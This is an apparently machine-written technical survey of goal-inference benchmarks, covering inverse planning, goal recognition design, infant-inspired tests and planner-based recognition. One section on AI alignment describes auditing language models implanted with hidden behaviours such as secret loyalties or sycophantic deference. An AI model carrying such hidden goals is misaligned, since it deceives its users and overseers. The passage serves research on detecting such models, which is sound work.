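# Benchmarks for inferring the hidden goals of agents from their behaviour

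## What these benchmarks test

A goal-inference benchmark measures how well an observer can work out an agent's goal by watching it act. The benchmark's designer gives the agent a goal to pursue as it moves through a simulated world, hides that goal from the observer, and then compares the observer's answer with the actual goal. Researchers in cognitive science, automated planning and machine learning have built such tests under different names, and many of the tests are mazes.

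In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed sixteen volunteers animations of a small circle moving through a room towards one of three letters, A, B or C. The room, seen from above, was 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall rising from the bottom edge. The circle moved one square at a time and left a trace. The researchers chose its goal before producing each path. Each animation stopped partway, and the volunteers picked the letter they thought the circle was most likely heading for and rated the other two against it. While the circle was rounding an unbroken wall on a path that suited A and B equally well, they gave those two letters similar ratings. Once it had moved one step past the wall towards either corner, they clearly favoured one of the two.

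### The five parts

A goal-inference benchmark has an environment, an observed agent, an observation channel, an observer and a score. Distinguishing these parts is useful because a designer can change one without changing the others, and because a poor result may come from the agent or the channel rather than the observer.

The environment determines where the agent can be, what it can do there and which goals it might have. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses a 9-by-9 grid with one obstacle and up to six candidate goals, and a simulated robot arm that reaches for one of up to four points. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a pedestrian map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend a class.

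The observed agent turns a goal into behaviour. In Doering and colleagues' simulator, it takes a slightly noisy, nearly shortest path, though it may wrongly believe that a destination is closed and go somewhere else. Elhadad and colleagues built three kinds of agent for the same grid: one takes the shortest route, one consistently prefers certain routes, and one makes unnecessary movements. Designers can easily neglect this part of a benchmark. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) reports that the dataset generally used for goal recognition, which goes back to Ramírez and Geffner in 2009, does not include different sequences of observations for the same goal. A high score on it therefore doesn't show how well the observer would do if the agent took another, equally sensible route.

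The observation channel determines how much the observer sees of the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its states and actions in one episode. The observer usually sees only part of it. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) shows the observer 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the trajectory, either as consecutive steps from the start or as steps scattered throughout. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the observer a list of actions without the resulting states, as is usual in classical goal recognition.

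The observer can be a volunteer, a planning program, a neural network or, as in that last paper, a language model. Shamir and colleagues give the standard definition of the task, in which the observer receives a description of the domain, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations, and returns the goal that best explains the observations. Providing the candidates makes the task multiple choice, so the observer never has to come up with a goal outside the set.

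The last part of a benchmark is the score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of episodes in which the observer's first choice is the true goal, but a percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. With Doering and colleagues' 24 destinations, blind guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time. An observer that ignores the current walk and names the place the agent has visited most often is right 12.3 per cent of the time. One that combines this visit history with a good model of how the agent moves is right 34.8 per cent of the time after half the path and 93.1 per cent after all of it. Doering and colleagues treat this last observer as an approximate ceiling, although one of their trained networks scored slightly higher at the halfway point, with 36.3 per cent. A score of 35 per cent at that point is therefore close to what the evidence supports, even though it looks low.

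A benchmark in the strict sense compares the answer with the agent's hidden goal. The 2009 maze study used the same setup, but Baker and colleagues wanted to know how people infer goals, so they measured how closely several computer models matched the volunteers' ratings.

### Why designers simulate the behaviour

Recordings of real people would be more lifelike, but they don't include labels for what each person was trying to do. As Doering and colleagues write, "no ground-truth labels exist in the wild", so researchers who use recordings need a substitute. For its tests on pedestrians and vehicles, *WoRD* (2026) builds the candidate goals by clustering the endpoints of the recorded tracks, with a radius of 3.5 metres. Endpoints are a fair substitute when people reach their destinations, but they give the wrong goal for a walker who gave up and turned back. If a walker changed plans halfway,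 they give the second goal for the whole walk.

A simulation starts with a goal and generates behaviour from it, so the label exists before the behaviour does. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) describes this process in the Monroe domain, a plan-recognition test that Blaylock and Allen introduced in 2005. A program samples a goal, generates a starting situation for it, and then works out a valid plan. Doering and colleagues give a second reason for wanting labels, because without them nobody can tell whether an observer infers mental states or has only picked up on something that correlates with them.

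The drawback of simulation is that the behaviour is only as realistic as the program that generates it. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that their program assumes an approximately rational agent with fixed beliefs and one goal per episode, and they regard controlled simulation as a starting point before richer settings.

### From a goal to a sequence of actions

To give an agent a goal that is known exactly, a designer needs an exact account of what having a goal amounts to. The usual one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

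- a set of states S, such as the squares on which the agent can stand;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, which gives a number to each state or action;
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory.

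In this scheme, a goal can be a target state or a reward function. Baker and colleagues began with a target, the square with the right letter on it, and turned it into a reward function. Until the agent arrived, it received a penalty of 1 for each step along the grid, √2 for each diagonal step and 1 for each turn it stood still. The shortest path therefore earns the highest total reward. Reward functions can also describe goals that no single target captures, such as a walker's wish to get home by way of a park if the detour is small. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the reward function from behaviour, but many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

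One can compute a value Q(s, a) for each action from the rewards. This is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and continues from there. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest Q. Few designers want to assume perfect rationality, because people make mistakes, and an observer who expected perfection would have to rule out the true goal after the first mistake.

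The most common remedy is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best:

π(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s.

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) applies this to people, using β to measure how consistent their decisions are. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) also considers negative values, which make the agent avoid its goal.

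A T-shaped maze illustrates the formula. A stem three cells long leads up to a long cross-corridor, with goal L at the left end and goal R at the right. Each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. An agent with goal L has reached the junction and can turn left or right. Turning right adds two steps to its path, one away from L and one back, however long the corridor is. The formula therefore gives a left turn the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)), which is 0.5 for β = 0, 0.88 for β = 1 and 0.98 for β = 2.

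A simpler agent, called ε-greedy, takes the best action with probability 1 − ε. Papers differ on what it does the rest of the time. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), it takes one of the other actions. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, it picks at random from all the actions, including the best one. At the junction, with ε = 0.2, the first agent turns the right way 80 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent.

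The ε-greedy agent also ignores how bad a mistake is. Choosing between two actions, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the worse one about 12 per cent of the time if it adds two steps to the route, but only about once in 22,000 choices if it adds ten. An ε-greedy agent makes both mistakes equally often. Both models have the weakness of treating every departure from the best route as noise. Elhadad and colleagues object that people depart from it in patterned ways, out of habit or because they like a particular street, which a Boltzmann model often cannot capture.

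### Online and retrospective inference

In online inference, the observer infers the agent's goal while the episode is still running, using only the steps so far. In retrospective inference, it sees the whole trajectory after the episode has ended and must say what the goal was at some earlier point.

Online and retrospective inference can give very different results in the T-maze. An agent climbing the stem takes the same steps whether it wants L or R, so an online observer at the second cell can do no better than an even guess. A retrospective observer who has seen the agent reach L can say with some confidence that L was also the goal at the second cell, provided that the goal stayed the same. If the goal may have changed, the later steps are weaker evidence of what it was at the second cell.

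Baker and colleagues ran both versions. In the retrospective one, another sixteen volunteers watched the longest version of each path, then rated which goal the moving figure "had in mind" at an earlier point marked with a red cross. They had seen more of the path than the first group, but their ratings showed more uncertainty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the task was harder, and that people may have expected more erratic movement because the instructions mentioned doubt about how the figures choose where to go.

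### Where the problem came from

Computer scientists encountered this problem, which they called plan recognition, in the 1970s and 1980s, when they wrote programs to follow stories, interpret what people say or assist them at a computer. Most of this early work dealt with one application at a time. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) aimed for a general treatment, and the thesis *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (Kautz, 1987) gave what it presents as the first formal description of the process.

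*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) describes a program that infers what a person is doing by logical deduction from a library of plans. In one example, the library holds four complete activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. If someone gets a gun, the program deduces that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank, because only those activities include that step. If the person then goes to a bank, the program selects robbery, because it explains both observations with one activity, while the alternative requires both hunting and cashing a cheque. The logic cannot express that hunters are far more common than bank robbers, and Kautz granted that a probabilistic approach has the advantage there.

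Kautz also used an older distinction between intended recognition, where the observer can assume that the agent chooses its actions to make its purpose clear, and keyhole recognition, where the observer cannot assume this. The mazes described above are keyhole tests.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward function would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal, rather than which plan from a library the agent was following. They had two uses in mind: machines that learn a skill from a demonstrator, and scientific study of what a natural system is optimising. Later that decade, Baker and colleagues brought the idea into cognitive science to explain how people understand one another. They proposed that an observer runs a planner in reverse, estimating how probable the observed steps would be under each candidate goal and using Bayes'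 rule to combine this with how likely each goal was beforehand. Their maze study appeared in 2009, the same year as the work by Ramírez and Geffner that became the model for much of goal recognition in automated planning. These lines of research have never fully merged, and Shamir and colleagues still describe goal recognition as fragmented, with benchmarks and evaluation protocols that do not match.

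### The use in AI alignment

Some papers cite AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as a reason for this work. In Elhadad and colleagues' work, the AI system is the observer and the agent it observes may be a person. A robot that helps someone must infer that person's goal, often from their movements alone.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) reverse the roles, so that the AI system is the one being observed. Training leaves a language model with preferences and goals that are "not explicitly encoded", so Bou and colleagues treat the model's outputs as behaviour and infer a reward function from them. To test this method on a model whose reward they already knew, they trained one to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward, and compared the inferred reward function with the classifier.

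*AuditBench* (2026) applies the same design on a larger scale. It consists of 56 language models, each implanted with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An investigator program has to identify the behaviour. It can question the model over many turns, whereas the volunteers in the maze experiment could only watch. The target is also defined more loosely than a destination, since one of the implanted behaviours, sycophantic deference, is as much a habit as a goal.

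## Designing environments that make goals distinguishable

If an agent would take the same next step under every candidate goal, an observer who sees that step learns nothing about which goal the agent has, however well the observer reasons. The layout of the environment determines how many such steps there are, and so limits how well any observer can score.

### Where the evidence lies in the T-maze

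In the T-maze, the agent starts in the lowest of the stem's three cells and always moves up in the stem. Three steps bring it to the junction, the middle cell of the cross-corridor, which is equally far from L and R. In the corridor, the agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. Both goals are equally likely before the episode starts.

The value of a step as evidence depends on how probable it is under each goal. A step up the stem is certain under both goals, so it leaves the odds even. A left step on the corridor has probability 0.8 under L and 0.2 under R, which multiplies the odds in favour of L by 4. After one left step, the probability of L is 80 per cent. After two, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is about 94 per cent. A right step divides the odds by 4, cancelling a left step. If the agent is k cells to the left of the junction,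 the odds in favour of L are 4 to the power k, whether it walked straight there or went back and forth.

### Worst-case distinctiveness

Goal recognition design is the study of how to change an environment so that agents reveal their goals early. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced the problem and a measure for it, worst-case distinctiveness (wcd). A path is non-distinctive if optimal paths to two different goals both begin with it. The wcd of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive path, which is the largest number of steps an optimal agent can take before its goal becomes clear.

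In the T-maze, the shortest routes to the two goals both begin "up, up, up" and separate at the fourth step, so the wcd is 3. Starting the agent one cell higher lowers the wcd to 2. Moving goal L into the right-hand arm instead, two cells from the junction, raises it to 5, because an agent bound for R now walks the whole route to L first. Keren and colleagues prove that the wcd never exceeds the distance to the second-farthest goal, so 5 is the maximum with L in that position, five steps from the start.

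Less obviously, adding a wall can lower the wcd without lengthening the shortest route to either goal. Suppose the designer cuts a side passage that turns left off the stem at its second cell, runs up beside the stem and joins the corridor one cell left of the junction. The route to L through the passage is exactly as long as the old one. The wcd stays at 3, because it measures the worst case and an agent bound for L may still use the stem. If the designer then walls off the corridor just left of the junction, an agent bound for L has to take the passage. The wcd falls to 1, because the agent now turns off the stem after one step.

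Keren and colleagues allow only redesigns that do not lengthen the shortest routes. In their example, passengers enter an airport hall at one point and head for either domestic or international flights. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes passengers turn immediately, which reduces the wcd to 0.

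Computing the wcd by listing every optimal path is slow because there may be a great many. Keren and colleagues instead give a planning program one problem for each pair of goals. In each problem, two imaginary agents start together and head for different goals. Each step they take together has slightly less weight than two separate steps, and once they split up, they continue alone. The plan with the lowest total weight keeps them together for as long as possible, and the number of steps before they split up is the wcd for that pair. The reductions must add up to less than the weight of one step, or the plan might include a detour.

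This definition assumes that agents act optimally, that the outcome of each action is certain and that the observer sees everything. Many simulated agents do not act optimally. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, let the airport passengers exceed the shortest route by up to two steps. This raises the wcd from 4 to 6. The single barrier no longer lowers it, and three are needed to reduce it to 0. In the T-maze, the same allowance raises the wcd from 3 to 5 because the agent, whichever goal it has, can climb to the junction and use its two spare steps to step right and back.

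An agent that takes the best step with probability 0.8 has no fixed limit on suboptimal steps, so no number of steps proves what its goal is. For this agent, the wcd of 3 marks where evidence about the goal begins, and the 0.8 probability determines how quickly that evidence builds up.

In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) study agents that systematically depart from the best route, for instance because they overvalue immediate rewards. They simulate the agent's path to each goal and count the opening actions that all the paths share. They then train a neural network to predict this count from the layout, so they can quickly search through possible changes, including removing and adding walls. They report that the redesigned environments made people's goals easier to recognise in experiments with human participants. Actions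 with random outcomes have been harder to handle. According to Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, the first formal definition of worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) for such actions did not match its intended meaning.

A designer may also want to make goals harder to distinguish. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers both goal transparency and goal privacy, which is useful against an adversary. A benchmark needs some layouts that reveal the goal early and some that hide it. If the agents are optimal and the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 0 in every layout, an observer that always commits to a goal after one step will score as well as one that waits when the evidence is ambiguous.

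### Separating an object from a place

Some goals remain indistinguishable however long we watch the agent in the same environment. If the T-maze has a ball at the left end and a toy bear at the right, an agent that goes left eight times may want the ball or may want to be at the left end. Both goals lead to the same action at every step, so another eight visits would not help. Swapping the toys would help, because an agent that wants the ball would then go right, while one that wants to be at the left end would still go left.

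In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested infants by swapping the positions of two toys. Babies of 5 and 9 months first watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. After the swap, they looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the reach to the left was more familiar. They had apparently expected the hand to go for the ball.

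*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), turns this and related infant studies into a test for both babies and machines. Simple shapes move about a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which the agent behaves consistently, followed by a test trial with two possible endings. In the preference task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place, and then the objects swap places. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new path to its usual object. In the unexpected ending, it takes its usual path and arrives at the other object. An observer that has learned only the agent's movement will therefore be surprised by the expected ending instead of the unexpected one.

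The benchmark uses violation of expectation, a method from infant research that compares surprise at two events, so the observer never has to name a goal. Researchers measure infants' surprise by how long they look. For a program that predicts the agent's next action or the next video frame, Gandhi and colleagues use the largest prediction error in the trial. The program gets a pair right if its error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), which applies the method to videos of physical events, states the underlying assumption that plausible videos should produce smaller errors than implausible ones if a program's predictions capture how the world works.

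Other tasks in the benchmark use the same format:

- In the multi-agent task, the observer should not expect a newcomer to share the first agent's preference.
- In the inaccessible-goal task, barriers surround the preferred object, and the observer should no longer be surprised if the agent goes to the other one.
- In the efficiency tasks, an obstacle moves or disappears, and the observer should expect an agent that has been efficient so far to take the new shortest path. It should have no such expectation of an agent that was already making detours.
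- In the instrumental tasks, the agent has been using a key to remove a barrier, and the observer should expect it to fetch the key only when the barrier is in the way.

In one version of the efficiency task, the inefficient path takes as long as the efficient one, so an observer cannot succeed merely by expecting short videos.

### How infants and programs did

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom, with 47 to 49 infants in each task of the main experiment. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in two of the six tasks. They expected the agent to go to its usual object after the swap, and they expected an efficient agent to stay efficient. The first result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), though an earlier, smaller experiment found the same thing. In the other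 four tasks, the infants showed no clear expectation.

Infants' failure on the multi-agent task may be due to its design. The newcomer appears only in the expected ending, and Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may have looked at it simply because it was new. Earlier studies that found agent-specific expectations had shown the newcomer in both endings.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks that had learned from thousands of background episodes. All three did very well when an efficient agent had to find a new shortest path, but none passed the preference task. One scored 26.3 per cent, so far below chance that it must have learned something systematic, and it had learned to expect the agent to go to the same place. The other two scored about 48 per cent and predicted in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the closer object. Stojnić and colleagues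 measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' and found distances from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical observer with a surprise score of zero on everything would have been closer, at 0.143.

Later programs used different methods. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) uses a video transformer, a network that relates patches of one frame to patches of others. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduces IRENE, a network that reads the layout from a data file supplied with each video and represents it as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational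 and has preferences among the objects. The model infers those preferences and the agent's β from the familiarisation trials, without a large trained network.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each program ranked correctly.

| Task | Best 2021 network | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
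| Inaccessible goal | 80.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency, familiar path | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency, irrational agent | 73.3 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Key, barrier in the way | 62.5 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The Bayesian model comes close to solving the benchmark, helped by receiving the positions of things as symbols and by a measure of surprise that Tan and colleagues tuned on synthetic episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison because of its strong assumptions and because those episodes resembled the test. The model assumes that an agent's goal is always an object, so "go to the left end" is not among its hypotheses and the swap cannot mislead it. Its preference score therefore shows that this assumption works, but not that the model learned it.

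IRENE does well on the multi-agent task, which is meant to test whether an observer ties preferences to particular agents, yet it performs at chance when tested on whether an agent has a preference at all. A simplified version that received only the relations between neighbouring things scored 98.2 per cent on the multi-agent task and also stayed at chance on preference. Perhaps both versions respond to the new agent itself, as the infants may have done.

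### Ruling out simpler explanations

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark of 9,240 short 3D animations, developed at the same time as Gandhi and colleagues' Baby Intuitions Benchmark. It covers two questions that theirs does not. In the hidden-obstacle scenario, the agent jumps while behind a screen, and the observer should infer that the screen hides an obstacle. In the cost-reward scenario, the agent crosses a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but only an easy obstacle to reach another. When both objects first appear together, the observer should expect the agent to choose the one it worked harder to reach.

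Each scenario comes in several versions, so that a cruder rule that succeeds on one will fail on another. In two of the preference scenario's four versions, the preferred object is also easier to reach in the test video. A neural network that summarises the agent's past behaviour and predicts its next path scored 100 per cent on both. It scored 73 and 53 per cent on the other two, where the objects are equally easy to reach. In the cost-reward scenario, it likewise scored 100 per cent where the preferred object was easier to reach and 63 per cent where it was not. A network that predicts the agent will go to whichever object is easier to reach would produce this pattern. The pattern is not visible in the network's average over the whole benchmark, which was 86 per cent, not far below a single human rater's 91 per cent.

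Shu and colleagues also left some versions of the scenarios out of the training data. In one version of the efficiency scenario, the surprising video shows the agent passing straight through a wall. The network ranked every such pair correctly when its training had included that version, but only 5 per cent when it had not. It had apparently learned to expect nearly straight paths even when a wall was in the way. A model that combines inverse planning with a physics simulator lost little when versions were left out, with overall accuracy falling from 96 to 94 per cent. However, it needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene, which Shu and colleagues note will often be unavailable outside a simulation.

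AGENT is well designed, but few researchers seem to have used it. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on it but found no published code for the benchmark or its models, and they found it extremely difficult to rebuild the method from the paper. As of 2024, they knew of no other paper that had used AGENT.

### Choosing goals and layouts

Adding goals makes blind guessing less successful, which widens the gap between a guesser's score and a good one, but it can also raise the wcd. The wcd of a set of goals is the largest value for any pair, so an extra goal can never lower it, and one close pair can determine it. In the T-maze, a third goal one cell short of L would raise the wcd from 3 to one less than the distance to L, although the paths to L and R would still separate at the junction. A designer therefore learns more from the values for all the pairs than from the maximum.

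Random layouts keep an observer from memorising where the goals are. For each AGENT trial, a program randomly chooses the obstacles, textures, shapes, colours and starting positions, within the limits of the trial type. In a maze, random layouts will sometimes put one goal on the way to another. The designer can compute the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of each layout to find those cases, then discard them or report them separately.

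Randomising one feature does not remove shortcuts that use another. In the background episodes of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark that involve a key, the key is always right next to the agent. Hein and Diepold found that in 47 per cent of test cases their video transformer at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key, even though the key was mostly far away. The network also often predicted that the barrier would vanish near the end of the video, although the agent had not used the key, because the barrier had always gone by that point in training. Its overall accuracy on the instrumental tasks was 84.7 per cent.

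Goal frequency is the simplest shortcut. If L is the goal in 80 per cent of T-maze episodes, an observer that always answers L is right 80 per cent of the time. With balanced goals, an observer can't do as well until it sees the first step on the corridor. The visit-history baseline of Doering and colleagues measures how much an observer can gain from goal frequency. Researchers can check for a similar shortcut from position by scoring an observer that receives the layout and the starting point but no behaviour, because any score above chance comes from the design.

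Leaving some layouts and kinds of agent out of training makes it harder for an observer to succeed through habits learned there. Gandhi and colleagues objected that some earlier tests drew training and test episodes from the same distribution. In their own training episodes, an agent either crosses the grid to a single object or chooses between two objects right beside it, while in the preference test it has to do both at once. Training also includes no inefficient agents. Hein and Diepold think this is why their network made slightly larger errors on an agent that had always been inefficient than on one that had suddenly become so. The errors should have been larger for the second agent, and the network scored 34.1 per cent.

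Even with held-out tasks, a model that has learned less can get a higher average score. Bortoletto and colleagues retrained IRENE on every combination of the four training tasks. It scored 71.5 per cent on the instrumental tasks when trained on all four, but about 87 per cent when trained only on the single-object task, which has no key. In two of the three instrumental tests the barrier is missing or harmless, so a network that has never learned about keys and expects the agent to head for the object will usually be right.

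## Inferring a single fixed goal

Inverse planning uses an agent model's action probabilities in reverse, to get from actions back to goals. Suppose the observer sees states s₀ to s_T and actions a₁ to a_T, and the goal g stays the same throughout. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, or the probability of g after seeing the behaviour, is

P(g | behaviour) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₀, g) × P(a₂ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_{T−1}, g).

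P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the episode starts. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and divides each result by the sum of the results. The full product also includes the transition probabilities, but these cancel because the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent's goal is.

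In the T-maze, the odds for R start even. Steps up the stem do not change them, and each step to the right multiplies them by 4. Three steps to the right therefore make the odds 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or about 0.985. An uneven prior changes only the starting odds. If L is the goal in 80 per cent of episodes, the odds for R start at 1 to 4, and the same three steps bring them to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

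### When the observer misjudges the agent

The factor of 4 depends on the observer's assumption that the agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.8. The designer knows this figure, but the observer may have to guess it. The table shows the probability an observer would assign to R after three steps to the right, for different assumed reliabilities.

| Assumed reliability | Odds factor per step | P(R), even prior | P(R), prior of 80% for L |
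|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.771 | 0.458 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 4 | 0.985 | 0.941 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.9999 | 0.9994 |

With an even prior, all three observers name the same goal because each effectively compares the number of steps to the right with the number to the left. They are therefore equally accurate, but their confidence differs greatly. The observer who assumes 0.95 expects to be wrong about once in 6,900 such cases but is actually wrong once in 65.

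With an uneven prior, the error also changes the answers. The observer who assumes 0.6 doesn't switch from L to R until the fourth step to the right. The one who assumes 0.95 switches after the first step, with 83 per cent confidence in R, when the evidence supports only 50 per cent.

Assuming that the agent never makes mistakes is even worse. If the agent steps right and then back, its behaviour has probability zero under both goals, so the formula gives no answer.

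### Comparing the costs of plans

The product formula requires the value Q of each action in the states the agent visits, for every candidate goal. Baker and colleagues could compute these values for a small room, but some planning problems have more states than any computer could list. Programs from automated planning, called planners, find a sequence of actions leading to a goal without visiting every state. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) showed how to use planners for goal recognition.

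Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method keeps a candidate goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. A planner finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal, first without restrictions and then with the observed actions required. If the two costs are equal, the goal is kept. To require the actions, Ramírez and Geffner add a marker for each one, which the agent can set only by performing that action after the earlier observed ones. They then add the markers to the goal, which makes the task an ordinary planning problem.

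One example uses six lettered blocks that an agent stacks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word can be spelled in 14 actions, but only "tray" still can when the plan has to include the observed actions, so it is the only candidate left.

This method does not allow for mistakes by the agent. In the T-maze, a single step to the right eliminates L, because no shortest route to L includes that step. An agent with reliability 0.8 takes a wrong first step in the corridor in one episode out of five, and the observer then permanently discards the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner noted that the method filters goals without weighting them.

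They supplied the weights a year later. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compare two costs for each goal G: c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observations O, and c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β·[c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])).

Bayes' rule then combines this with the prior. As in the Boltzmann-rational agent, a larger β means a more reliable agent.

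In the T-maze, setting β to about 0.69 makes a step in the right direction four times as likely as one in the wrong direction. Three steps to the right add six steps to the route of an agent bound for L, so P(O | L) = 1/65. Every route to R includes those three steps, so the cost of avoiding them is infinite and P(O | R) = 1. The odds for R are 65 to 1, almost the same as the 64 to 1 from the product formula. After only one step to the right, the two methods differ more, with odds of 5 to 1 from this method and 4 to 1 from the product formula.

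Comparing with plans that avoid the observations also separates goals that the 2009 method treats alike. Suppose an agent that cannot move diagonally takes its first step upwards, and the three candidate goals are straight above it, above and to the left, and above and to the right. All three have a shortest route that begins with an upward step. Only the goal straight above would take longer to reach without that step, so it becomes the most likely. The true goal therefore does not always rank first, even when the agent acts optimally.

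The formula is also approximate, because it considers only the optimal plan that fits the observations and the optimal plan that doesn't. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half. If the agent were equally likely to choose any of the four, the probability would be one quarter.

### What the planner calls cost

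The method runs a planner twice for each candidate goal, so 20 candidate words require 40 runs. An observer must repeat these runs to update its answer after every step.

Ramírez and Geffner tested three ways of running the planners on six domains. On the 20-word block problem, an optimal planner always placed the hidden word among the most likely goals, but it took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but it never placed the hidden word among the most likely goals when given 10 per cent of the actions, and did so in only 73 per cent of problems when given all of them. Ramírez and Geffner describe the faster planner's quality as not far behind, which is fair for the other five domains, where it always succeeded with full observations, but not for the block problem.

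Later researchers replaced the planner runs with estimates. In *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues (2020) solve two linear programs per goal, one with the observations and one without. These programs estimate how many times each action must occur but ignore the order of the actions, so they are much easier to solve than a planning problem. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out that recognition can be only as good as the estimates.

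Another fast method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has seen. Landmarks are actions that every plan for the goal must include. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* compares this method with four language models on four planning domains. The landmark method's answer included the true goal in 44.8 per cent of problems when a tenth of the actions were visible and in 98.8 per cent when all of them were. It took a few seconds per problem.

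The best language model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, rose from 67.3 to 96.9 per cent. Its lead at the start is partly due to the scoring, because it named an average of 4.9 goals per problem and the landmark method only 1.3. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, rose from 47.3 to 78.5 per cent. The older GPT-4o scored 44 per cent with a tenth of the actions visible, 32 per cent with three tenths and only 45 per cent with all of them, so it apparently made little use of the extra evidence. The prompt may have reduced the models' performance. It asked for scores before any explanation and did not mention that actions might be missing, and some models treated the gaps as impossible moves.

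### Agents that plan only a little way ahead

The methods so far place the agent's errors in its actions or in the cost of its overall plan. People also fail because they don't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model this kind of error with an agent that alternates between planning and acting:

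1. If the agent has a plan that covers its current state, it takes the next action in that plan.
2. Otherwise, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops. The average in the main experiments is 38.
3. It searches for a route, usually examining the states that look closest to the goal first, with some randomness.
4. When the budget runs out, it adopts the route to the state it selected last, even if that state is far short of the goal, and starts following it.

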